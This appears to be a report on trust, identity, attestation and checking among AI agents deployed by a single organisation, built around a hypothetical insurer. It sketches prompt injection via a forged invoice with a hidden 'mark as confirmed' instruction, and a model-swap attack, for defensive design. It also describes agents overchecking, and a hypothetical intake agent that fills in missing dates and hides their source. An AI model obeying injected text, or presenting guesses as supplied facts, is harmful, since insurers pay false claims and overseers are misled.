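# Trust and risk allocation in multi-agent systems under a single deploying organisation

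## When one organisation deploys every agent

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that can affect what one another does or knows. Companies use such systems to answer IT requests from staff, write software and repair network faults. In many of them, a single organisation has chosen, configured and deployed every agent. Trust and risk allocation in such a system concerns how far anyone has reason to rely on each agent's work, and who bears the loss when that reliance goes wrong. Common ownership means nobody has to work out who an agent belongs to, but it doesn't prevent one agent from misreading an invoice and another from paying it based on that error.

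### Agents and the links between them

In the literature on multi-agent risk, "agent" mostly means a large language model together with software that lets it work in a loop, though in a broader sense chess engines and self-driving cars are agents too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes the loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and repeats. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, translates the model's text into actions and the results back into text. It can also hold an action until a person approves it. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies particular tools, memory and access to services.

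An agent in this sense must have the loop. A program that sends every invoice through the same fixed series of model calls is a workflow, however sophisticated each call is. The difference matters for risk because only a workflow's designer can list its steps in advance.

An organisation can specify an agent once and run many copies of it, called instances. Each instance has its own context, the text available to the model when it produces the next step. Two instances of one specification can have different facts in their contexts and reach different decisions, so Reid and colleagues count them as separate agents.

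Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts and to whom its actions are attributed. The deploying organisation, or deployer, configures and runs the agents and is responsible for them. The deployer and the principal can be different. For example, when a company runs an assistant that books travel for its staff, the company is the deployer, but the principal for each booking is the employee who requested it.

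Several agents become a system when they are linked. A link is any channel through which one agent's behaviour comes to depend on another's, such as a structured call from one program to another, a message in ordinary language, or a file that both agents read and write. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has all three, and Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how they work. The main session can start subagents through a tool call, and each subagent works in its own context and returns its result to the caller. In a team mode, which is experimental and off by default, one session leads and the others join as teammates, each a separate instance. Each message to a teammate goes into a file that serves as that teammate's mailbox. The team usually shares a task list as well. A teammate that has finished one task claims the next free one, and a file lock stops two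 teammates from claiming the same task at once.

Shared files are the easiest channel to overlook. Two agents that never exchange a message still form a system if one edits a calendar and the other books meetings from it.

A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task, result or context to another, and the system's layout determines which agents pass what to which others. In a centralised layout, an orchestrator divides the work among subagents and assembles their results. Each subagent generally sees only its own part. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two looser layouts. In a collaborative swarm, agents work on a shared problem without an orchestrator and communicate often. In a distributed task force, each agent has its own standing job, such as personnel, finance or IT support, and contacts the others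 when their jobs overlap.

### Who sets the rules

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Governance here means the standing arrangements through which a principal directs, constrains and oversees its agents and remains accountable for what they do.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can set the rules for all of them. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, that organisation can specify, inspect and monitor each agent, and can intervene.

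Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they either agree among themselves or take from a platform owner. Each organisation governs only its own agents. The study's comparison is a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within a shared framework. A procurement agent that bargains with a supplier's agent under a standing contract would belong in this class.

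An open environment has no central authority. An agent on the public internet may meet agents its deployer knows nothing about, and any rules they share come from voluntary standards and public infrastructure.

This classification depends on where a company chooses to deploy its agents, not on their skill or number. A large team of very capable agents inside one company falls under singular governance. Even a single modest agent falls outside it if that agent deals with strangers on the web.

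Governance can also remain singular when the organisation uses outside suppliers. When a vendor runs the underlying model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the organisation as joint deployers of one agent. They judge governance by authority over the system and do not require the deployer to implement every control itself.

The meaning of "one organisation" is less clear. The department places any system used entirely internally under singular governance. Reid and colleagues count any unit with governing authority as an "organisation", even a division or a team, and they class internal agents that work across business units as federated. Their definition is better for assessing risk. If the finance division cannot inspect or stop the personnel division's agent, it has no control over that agent, even though both divisions belong to the same company. Governance is singular when someone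 in the company can, in practice, set the rules for both.

### Grounds for trust

Within a single organisation, a deployer can rely on an agent because it knows first-hand where the agent came from and how its own staff configured it. Under federated governance, a third party vouches for the agent, such as a platform that admits only participants who meet its terms. In an open system, the deployer distrusts other agents by default and has to rely on what it can verify itself, including how an agent has behaved so far. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent can manipulate a record of good behaviour. For example, a dishonest trader can deliver small orders faithfully and then cheat on a large one.

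All of these are grounds for trust, which is a stance one party takes towards another. Trustworthiness is the property of the other party that warrants that stance. Either can exist without the other. An insurer may trust an agent because its own engineers set it up, even though the agent regularly misreads handwritten receipts. The same insurer may turn away a stranger's agent that would have read every receipt correctly. Trust by provenance is therefore warranted only so far as an agent's history indicates how it will behave on the task at hand.

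Reid and colleagues argued in their 2025 study that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, because some failures arise only when agents interact. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources accordingly treats the main concern under singular governance as whether the deployer's own agents work well together, rather than what a counterpart intends.

### What organisations run today

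Help desks are among the simplest deployments. Equinix, a data-centre company, uses software from the vendor Moveworks to send employees' requests to the right expert or group, and Moveworks' *Equinix’s AI-powered L1 service desk makes IT queues disappear* reports 96 per cent accuracy. About one request in 25 therefore goes to the wrong place. This is a small nuisance when a person receives the request and can pass it on, but it would be a larger one if the receiver were another agent that treated the request as correctly addressed.

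Incident response gives agents more power, because they act on running infrastructure. Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's product for diagnosing and repairing faults in cloud services. Microsoft (2026) reports that it covers more than 3,000 of the company's internal services and has processed over 1.5 million incidents, resolving up to half without human intervention. Microsoft says operators can extend the agent with written procedures and their own subagents. The Australian telecommunications company Telstra (2026) demonstrated a proof of concept that detected an unplanned outage in a live cloud environment and moved critical network applications to healthy hardware. This took minutes, compared with hours previously. Telstra built the system with Red Hat, Dell and Cisco, but the network is Telstra's, and Reid and colleagues count the trial as singular governance. All of these figures come from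 companies that sell or run the systems.

In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues asked people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, who said that systems of deliberately connected agents were rare outside coding. Organisations each had several agents but had not built them into a system. Productivity agents that served different employees might interact by accident, through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Commercial coding tools, by contrast, already start worker agents and give them parts of a task in parallel. Some customer-facing services passed a query from a routing agent to a specialist. This was usually a single handoff with the whole context attached, and often only one agent was active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding between agents.

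Reid and colleagues had not yet seen any organisation deliberately link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. This is a little surprising, because their study a year earlier opened with the case for doing so, on the grounds that an agent that processes a new employee has to coordinate with one that provides computer access and one that sets up the payroll. The evidence is thin, though. The researchers thank ten people for the consultations and call the result a snapshot.

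Part of the explanation may be technical. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. An orchestrator with subagents fits the first description, and a set of departmental agents fits the second. Size has proved less of an obstacle. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

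### An insurer with four agents

Suppose that an insurer handles small home-contents claims with four agents.

- The intake agent reads the customer's form, photographs and receipts and fills in a record with the claim number, the policy number, the date of the incident, the amount and the supporting documents.
- The assessment agent compares the record with the policy, decides whether the policy covers the loss and sets a sum.
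- The payment agent is the only one that can move money. Below a limit that the insurer has fixed, it pays without waiting for a person.
- The audit agent can read everything that the others have written and can change none of it. It reports irregularities to a claims manager.

All four agents run on the same model, which the insurer rents from a vendor, but they have different instructions and permissions. After a storm, the insurer may start dozens of instances of each. The whole system is under singular governance as long as claimants fill in the form themselves rather than having agents act for them.

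Insurers already run systems much like this one. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. Nemo has seven agents. A planner starts the work, a cyber agent protects the data, others check coverage, the weather at the time and signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the sum. An audit agent then summarises the results for a member of staff, who decides on the payment. The claim reaches that person within five minutes of filing, and the customer gets an answer within a day or even hours, compared with the four days or more it could take before. Allianz is also working with Anthropic on agents that handle motor and health insurance claims from document intake to processing.

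The imaginary insurer differs from Allianz in one respect that matters a good deal. Allianz never automates a payout decision, whereas here the payment agent settles small claims alone. (Reid and colleagues also file Nemo under federated governance, since customers connect to it from outside on the company's terms.)

If the intake agent misreads a receipt for 45 dollars as one for 450, the assessment agent finds that the policy covers the loss and approves 450, and the payment agent pays it. The audit agent reports nothing because the three records it compares agree. The insurer knows the origin of all four agents and could have changed or stopped any of them, yet it has still lost 405 dollars, perhaps on each of several hundred claims that week. What could the assessment agent, or the claims manager, justifiably trust because the agents had a common origin? Which steps could the insurer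 have restricted, checked or halted? What risk remains after the insurer has done everything it can, and who bears it?

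## What a common origin proves about an agent

When the assessment agent receives a record from the intake agent, the insurer's software can confirm that it came from "one of our agents". That phrase covers at least five separate claims:

- The sender is who it says it is, not an outsider or some other agent.
- The sender runs the configuration that the insurer approved, with the same code, model and instructions.
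- The insurer, or someone acting for it, authorised this task.
- The sender is competent at the task.
- Nothing that the sender has read since it started has misled it.

A common origin supports claims about an agent's identity and configuration, because the deployer set both and can check them. It also supports claims about authorisation if the deployer keeps records of who asked for what. It can't establish that the agent is competent, because competence depends on the task. Nor can it rule out that the agent has been misled by information it received after launch.

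### How a deployer identifies its own agents

Many organisations can't yet prove even the identity of their agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed string that a program presents to a service. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, so it doesn't prove who is calling, as NIST, the American standards institute, points out in its post *Back to the Future*. If the insurer's four agents shared one key, the payment service could not tell the payment agent from the intake agent.

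Better practice begins before the agent runs, with a signed build. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes the process. The organisation's build system assembles the agent's software and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It then signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the software is what the build system signed. A signed manifest lists the hash, the version and the signer, and a similar file covers the model. For the insurer, these files define "the approved intake agent".

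The next step is to give the running program, or workload, an identity. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming workloads. South (2025) suggests it in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, as do Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. When an intake agent starts, a separate service inspects it from outside and may check which machine it runs on, what launched it and which build it came from. If the results satisfy the insurer's policy, the service issues a credential that ties the agent's name to a cryptographic key. The agent then proves its identity by using the key, so an attacker gains nothing by copying the name. Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must never see the credentials, since a malicious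 document could induce it to disclose them.

South notes that SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure where the agent runs. This seriously limits its use between companies, but a sole deployer has that knowledge and control. South therefore finds that existing methods work well when an agent uses several internal tools within a single organisation, but that difficulties grow when agents delegate to one another or cross the organisation's boundary.

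After a storm, when dozens of intake agents are running, one name for all of them would still be too coarse. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a separate identity for each instance. If instance 14 turns out to have read a malicious receipt, the insurer can then stop that instance and recheck only its claims. The Coalition's guide is slightly inconsistent, because it recommends eliminating shared accounts but also offers a "crew" pattern in which collaborating agents share one. A crew credential proves that a message came from the team, but not which member sent it.

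There is also some disagreement about how long an identity should last. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether an agent's identifying data should be fixed or change with the task. Kasselman and colleagues distinguish the name, which stays stable for as long as the workload identity exists, from the credentials that prove it, which expire quickly.

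### Attestation, expiry and renewal

A signed build shows what the insurer meant to run, and attestation checks whether that build is actually running. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an attack in which someone replaces the approved model while the agent keeps its credentials and keeps running. To catch this, an attestation engine compares the loaded model with the signed manifest and attaches the result to the agent's identity. If the check fails, the system blocks high-impact actions and starts to revoke the agent's access.

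The strongest version uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The environment generates a key and produces a signed statement binding the key to a measurement of the loaded code. An attestation service checks the statement and issues a short-lived token, which other agents and tools verify before they grant access. Altered code would produce a different measurement, so the statement would fail the check.

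The insurer can treat its instructions the same way. Otsuka and colleagues list a hash of the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives at the start, among an agent's typical identifiers. If anyone edits a word of the approved prompt, the hash no longer matches. The hash doesn't cover text that enters the agent's context afterwards.

Our insurer rents its model from a vendor, which makes the model harder to attest. The insurer can hash its own code and prompt, but not model weights stored on the vendor's computers. Unless the vendor supplies its own attestation, the insurer has only the vendor's statement about which version is answering. A published model card describes a model's training and intended use, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

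All of these checks go out of date, which is why credentials expire. Each renewal is a chance to repeat the checks, and Kasselman and colleagues treat short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. If the payment agent settles three claims a minute on a ten-minute credential, and the insurer stops it only by refusing renewal, up to 30 more payments can go out. South suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because a fast agent can do a lot of damage in a short time. Tokens also need protection from theft while they are valid, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on that in September.

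### What records add

A genuine payment agent with the approved configuration can still make a payment that nobody asked for. To show that a payment was authorised, the insurer needs a record that links it to a person or a policy. South observes that many systems log an agent's action as if the user had performed it, so nobody can later tell the agent's actions from the user's.

The remedy is a token that identifies both whoever granted the authority and the agent using it. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, an employee in accounts payable signs in and an invoice agent receives such a token. The payment service accepts the agent's request only if the employee has the right role, the supplier is on an approved list, the risk score is below 70 and the amount is no more than 5,000. Kasselman and colleagues require the log to record at least the agent, the user or system it acted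 for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, the risk assessment and any later revocation. With such entries, the insurer could show months later which rule allowed the payment on a particular claim.

The records prove that a permission existed, but not that it matched what the person wanted. People usually give an agent its task in ordinary language, and something has to translate the task into permissions. Kasselman and colleagues leave that translation outside the scope of their draft. A manager who writes "settle the storm claims quickly" may not have meant to include doubtful claims, but the resulting permission could cover them.

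Opinions differ on how much of this machinery is still missing. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the IETF draft came about, attributes the problem to an "assembly gap", meaning that the standards exist but nobody had put them together. (The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own version.) Otsuka and colleagues conclude instead that the gaps are structural and that engineering alone won't close them. The two positions are partly compatible, since Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, an identity standard, as ready for production. One of the gaps they consider structural is how to verify what an agent intends to do, which identity standards can't test, however they are combined.

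### Why origin doesn't establish competence

Suppose the insurer tests its intake agent on 1,000 receipts and it reads 980 correctly. Attestation lets the insurer apply that result to every instance with the same configuration. This is an advantage over an unknown party's agent, which might be running anything. But the test is the evidence of competence, and origin only establishes which test results apply. The insurer should still expect about 20 errors in the next 1,000 receipts, and probably more if the storm has left them water-damaged.

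Agents with identical configurations can still behave differently, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues note. Reid and colleagues write that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes of wording and often misstate their confidence. They argue that in many settings consistent success over repeated trials matters more than the ability to succeed under given conditions. The intake agent's misreading of the 45-dollar receipt as 450 was a failure of this kind. It happened even though the sender was genuine, its configuration was approved and the insurer had authorised the task.

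*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, gives a more general argument against relying on configuration. It proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break its permission rules. If such a procedure existed, one could apply it to an agent that simulates a chosen computer program and performs a forbidden deletion only if the program finishes. Judging that agent safe or unsafe would require determining whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

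The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds because it concerns all possible agents with unlimited running time. The insurer has only four agents and can stop each one after a fixed number of steps. If the payment service rejects every sum above 500 dollars, the insurer knows without analysing the agent that it won't pay out more than that in a single payment. The practical obstacle is that claimants can send the agent an endless variety of documents, so nobody can test them all beforehand.

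### What an agent reads after launch

Shi and colleagues divide each round of an agent's loop into belief (the agent's picture of its situation), intention (its plan) and permission (what the system lets it do). Each step adds new results to the agent's context and changes its beliefs, but its permissions typically stay as they were when it logged in. An agent allowed to read email could use that access to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on what it has just read.

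This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will process. The attack needn't alter the code, the model or the approved prompt, so if the insurer repeated its attestation right after the attack, every hash would still match.

### A genuine signature on a forged invoice

Now suppose a claimant uploads a forged invoice for 480 dollars, for a laptop that never existed. A genuine intake agent reads the invoice correctly, enters "laptop, 480 dollars" in the claim record and signs the record. The assessment agent finds that the policy covers laptops and approves the sum. The payment agent verifies the signatures and pays.

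Verifying a signature requires the record, the signature and the signer's public key. The check succeeds if the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that record, whether the amount entered for the laptop is 48 dollars or 48,000. The payment agent can therefore establish that the intake agent produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claimant bought a laptop.

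The record could mean that the claimant submitted an invoice for 480 dollars, or that the claimant paid 480 dollars for a laptop. The intake agent processed the upload, so its record is good evidence of the submission. But the insurer has only the claimant's word for the purchase. A short summary omits this distinction, and the signature then makes the claimant's word look like the insurer's own finding.

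More signatures from the insurer's agents wouldn't help if all the agents relied on the same upload. The insurer needs evidence that the claimant doesn't control, such as confirmation from the shop. An invoice signed by the shop would be better than an unsigned one, but it would prove only that the shop issued it, and a dishonest shop could issue a false invoice.

In a worse version, the forged invoice also contains a hidden instruction to mark the purchase as confirmed. The Coalition for Secure AI lists a similar case, in which a prompt injection causes an invoice agent to change supplier records and start fraudulent payments. If the injection works, the intake agent will write a false confirmation, and the insurer's software will sign that too.

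### Origin labels on shared files

The forged invoice gets through because the record shows who wrote it but not where the information came from. Shi and colleagues propose labelling information by source as it enters the system and tracking it as the agent forms its plans. In the insurer's claim file, the entry for the amount might read: "480 dollars; source, claimant's upload; extracted by intake instance 14; not independently confirmed." The payment agent could then refuse to treat the amount as an established fact, or ask for confirmation.

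A label is useful only if it survives copying and summarising. If an agent summarises nine internal documents and one customer upload, and the summary carries only the agent's name, the customer's text appears to come from the company. A cautious rule would give the summary the trust level of its least trusted source. In an insurance business, though, nearly every file contains something from a customer, so this rule would soon mark almost everything as doubtful. Labelling individual fields loses less information. It works well for dates and amounts but less well for free prose, where software can't easily tell which source influenced which sentence.

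The labels need protection from editing. South points to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which attaches tamper-evident metadata to digital files, as a model for recording what agents produce. Like a signature, a protected label doesn't prove that a figure is correct, but it lets the next agent see which figures still need checking.

Shi and colleagues also suggest a formula for using such information. The system multiplies its trust in the agent's information, *T_B*, by its trust in the agent's plan, *T_I*, and divides the product by the risk of the action, *R_P*:

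(*T_B* × *T_I*) / *R_P*

Above an upper threshold, the agent may act alone. Between the thresholds a person decides, and below the lower one the system blocks the action. Take a payment with a risk of 0.5 and a trust of 0.9 in the plan. If the shop has confirmed the purchase and trust in the information is also 0.9, the ratio is 1.62. If the only evidence is an upload with a trust of 0.4, it falls to 0.72. With thresholds of 1 and 1.5, the first payment would go ahead and the second would not. I have no objection to the logic, but

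 where do the numbers come from, a claims manager might ask. No instrument measures trust in a receipt, so the insurer would have to estimate these values from past claims, and a badly chosen 0.9 would let the forged invoice through again.

### One deployer, several objectives

A common owner removes one source of conflict between agents' objectives, but it does not guarantee that they share an objective. Reid and colleagues associate misaligned incentives with federated governance, where an agent's owner may profit at another owner's expense. The insurer's intake agent has no rival owner who gains when the assessment agent makes a mistake.

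An agent acts on its instructions and information, which only partly specify what the organisation wants. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to maximise the click-through rate, the share of viewers who click on an advertisement. The agent might pause campaigns, adjust bids and move funds through hundreds of operations within seconds. The company presumably also wants sales, a good reputation and a predictable budget, none of which appear in the instruction. If a finance agent in the same company is told to keep weekly spending steady, the two agents could repeatedly reverse each other's changes.

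The insurer could create a similar conflict without noticing. Suppose it tells the intake agent to send as few forms as possible back to customers, and tells the assessment agent to reject any claim without an incident date. Each instruction is reasonable, but the intake agent may start filling in missing dates from the weather report to avoid returning forms. The assessment agent then receives complete records, but can no longer tell from them whether the customer supplied the date. Attestation would not detect this conflict, because it would only confirm that both agents are running their approved instructions, and the conflict is in those instructions.

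Telling every agent everything the organisation wants has several problems. Few organisations have written this down in a form that settles how much accuracy to give up for speed, and a model is more likely to miss part of longer instructions. Agents with one deployer can also have different principals. For example, two employees' assistants may both try to book the last meeting room, each with valid authority from its own user. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a group whose members have different permissions, even when the members have a common goal.

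### How provenance compares with other grounds for trust

*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) lists six grounds for trust between agents, as distinguished by Hu and Rong: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. A brief is a credential that others can verify, a claim is an agent's description of itself, and proof relies on cryptographic evidence, including attestation. Provenance inside one organisation combines a brief with proof, and the deployer both issues the credentials and relies on them. This arrangement needs a central party that everyone trusts. *Trust Without Trusting* aims to avoid such a party across open networks, but acknowledges that central enforcement is strong within a single administrative domain.

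Staking requires an agent's owner to put up money, which the owner forfeits if the agent misbehaves. This can deter an outside owner, but it does little when one organisation deploys all the agents, because that organisation would be paying the penalty to itself.

Reputation can show the insurer how an agent has performed, which provenance can't. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as a public, verifiable history of reliability, and trust as the private threshold that a delegator sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent history may still fall short of the threshold for a risky job. A deployer is better protected than an outsider against a manipulated history, since it assigns the tasks and can keep the full record, including the failures. The record becomes less useful when the insurer changes the model or the prompt, because the history then belongs to a different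 configuration. Combining reputation with provenance helps most here, because version records show which past results still apply to the agent now running.

A constraint limits what an agent can do, regardless of what anyone believes about the agent. A payment service with a 500-dollar limit will refuse a 5,000-dollar request whether it comes from an impostor, a genuine agent that has misread a receipt, or a genuine agent misled by a forged invoice. It will also pay requests under the limit, such as the 480 dollars for the laptop.

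## How much agents rely on one another in practice

The assessment agent could catch some of the mistakes that pass under the insurer's 500-dollar limit by rereading each receipt before it accepts the intake agent's record. But rereading takes time and money, and most records are correct.

### When a check pays

Whether to check depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the record is wrong, the chance *d* that the check would catch the error, the loss *L* if the error goes through, and the cost *c* of the check. Checking pays if

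*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that 2 per cent of the intake agent's records are wrong, a second reading catches 80 per cent of errors, an uncaught error costs 500 dollars and a second reading costs 5 dollars. A second reading then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 dollars per record, so the assessment agent should check. If a clean history gives the insurer good reason to halve its estimate of the error rate, the expected saving falls to 4 dollars and the check costs more than it saves. The break-even error rate is 1.25 per cent.

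Establishing that *p* has fallen that far takes many checks. An agent at exactly the break-even rate would show an error in only 1 per cent of checks, because the check misses a fifth of errors. It would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 300 checks without a visible error. The insurer would therefore need about 300 consecutive checks without a visible error, at a cost of 1,500 dollars, before it could be fairly confident that checking no longer pays.

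By the same rule, some checks are not worth running, however little effort they take. For example, if the audit agent only compares three records that all repeat the same misreading, *d* is close to zero.

Unless someone builds this calculation into the system, how much an agent checks depends on the habits of its model. Asking the model about those habits doesn't work well. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of building trust between two instances of the same model, including a few turns of friendly conversation. They then measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, with investment games, and by whether one instance could persuade the other to change its answer. Approaches that raised trust by one measure often had little effect on trust by another measure, or lowered it. Friendly conversation also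 made the models easier to persuade with the same arguments, although it was no evidence that the arguments were right. The models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3) are now old, but the result is a good reason to study what agents do instead of what they report.

### The escape-room experiment

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by what agents gave up to avoid relying on one another. Four agents, A to D, played a series of games in which they needed a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent held the arithmetic puzzle for one part. For the other parts, it could see which agents had endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

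In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins as their score, and the others score nothing.

A, B and C were instances of the model under test. Chen scripted D to be right or wrong on a fixed schedule and never told the others when D was wrong, so they could only infer it from competing answers to D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

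Some models check often whatever happens, so a raw count of checks would confuse distrust with general caution. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. If a model that remembers a reliable D checks less than its memoryless version, Chen counts the difference as trust. The table gives the average number of checks per game on all teammates combined.

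| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When D was always right, the first four models cut their checking by about 60 to 85 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini checked somewhat less, though Chen's main table and appendix are inconsistent on whether the fall was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking barely changed.

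Chen argues that the models weren't checking less simply to save resources, because then they would have checked less whatever D did, whereas one early failure by D kept checking higher. That failure had this effect on Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Sonnet checked equally often with or without it. It's also doubtful how much of the fall in checking reflects trust in D specifically. Only about 7 per cent of GPT-5.1's checks without memory were on D, so most of its reduction must have come from checking the other teammates less, and the figures are better read as trust in the whole team.

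Opus and Sonnet checked more often when D was right for three games and then wrong for two. Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D was always right, and Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After D failed once, in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48 per cent of its checks at D and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28 per cent, up from 7 and 3 per cent in their memoryless versions. D's share stayed at about a quarter for Opus and Sonnet, so they checked teammates that had never failed about as often as they checked D. If a company's agents behaved like Opus and Sonnet, one faulty agent would lead to more checking at every handoff.

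Trust recovered more slowly than it first built up, and the recovery depended on when the failures occurred. When D was wrong in the first two games, Sonnet spent 57 per cent of its checks on D over the run. When D was wrong in games one and five, the share was 24 per cent. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. An agent that only counted failures would have treated the two cases alike. Chen suggests that the agents remember past games as a compressed story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" and two scattered ones do not. If so, a team could keep checking an agent too much long after a bad software release has been repaired, and could check too little when an agent has an occasional but persistent fault.

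GPT-5.1 scored highest on every schedule, with 2.60 to 3.80 coins per agent per game. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never formed trust, scored lowest on every schedule, with 0.69 to 1.17. This was only partly because it spent coins on checks. An agent that checks can't volunteer in the same round, and if every agent checks, the game eliminates one. On the schedules with failures, 99 per cent of Flash's deaths came from rounds in which no agent volunteered. The *c* in the rule therefore has to include the harm caused by delay, which could be fatal in this game.

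More trust was not always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 when D was always right but only 1.86 when D failed twice. Sonnet's score fell less, from 3.08 to 2.70, so it did better than Gemini in the second case.

Chen concludes that compulsory maximal checking is not a safety policy. This follows for work where waiting is dangerous, such as repairing a network during an outage. It's less convincing for home-contents claims, where little harm is done if the assessment agent spends another minute on a receipt. The experiment also doesn't rule out that Flash was indecisive for reasons unrelated to trust.

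The evidence comes from one game with simple arithmetic puzzles. Chen ran five series per model with a reliable D and ten for each schedule of failures, and limits the claims to the six releases tested. A scripted partner can't learn from being checked or change its behaviour to avoid checks. The agents also had no open discussion, so the game can't show whether an agent would abandon a correct answer to agree with the group.

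### Whether agents check the right things

Chen's game shows that some models check less when their partner is reliable, but it does not show whether they check the right amount. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios, each with three successive decisions, such as whether to delegate, check, help a partner or take over. The rules specify the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the right choice, which is the one with the lowest expected cost over the rest of the scenario.

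In one scenario, a partner is available for three jobs, the first and third in domain X and the second in domain Y. In each domain the partner is either good, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or weak, and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The initial chance that it is good is 70 per cent. Delegating is free, but failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12 respectively. A backup guarantees the result for 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 respectively, but using it gives no information about the partner. After the first job, a software change has a 40 per cent chance of resetting the partner in domain X to good or weak with equal probability.

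Suppose the agent delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. The chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent. The software change then lowers it to

0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725

The partner's chance of success on the last job is therefore

0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.735

Delegating that job has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the 3.5 for a backup. If the partner had failed the first job, the same steps would give a 51 per cent chance of success and an expected loss of 5.88, so the backup would be better. The result of the Y job should make no difference, because the rules make the two domains independent. An insurer that has just updated its intake agent faces a similar calculation, in which results from before the update still count, but less than they did.

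Chu and Huang tested seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, while Qwen3.8 27B did so in 56.5 per cent. The other five scored between 58.3 and 81.5 per cent. Some of Qwen's failures occurred because the testing software couldn't parse its answer, which ended the scenario.

Models often bought tests that were not worth the price. In 74 scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before work began, and in 32 of these the best choice was not to test. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Only GPT-5.6 Sol bought none. Together, the seven models bought 108 tests they should have skipped, including 61 that could not reduce later costs at all. In another case, a test cost 0.30 and saved an expected 0.046. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8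 of the other 42 scenarios.

Models could respond to evidence in the right direction and still pay too much for protection. In a scenario about contracts, the best choice was to keep the standard contract after a partner succeeded and buy a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought the performance contract after success and an even more expensive guarantee after failure.

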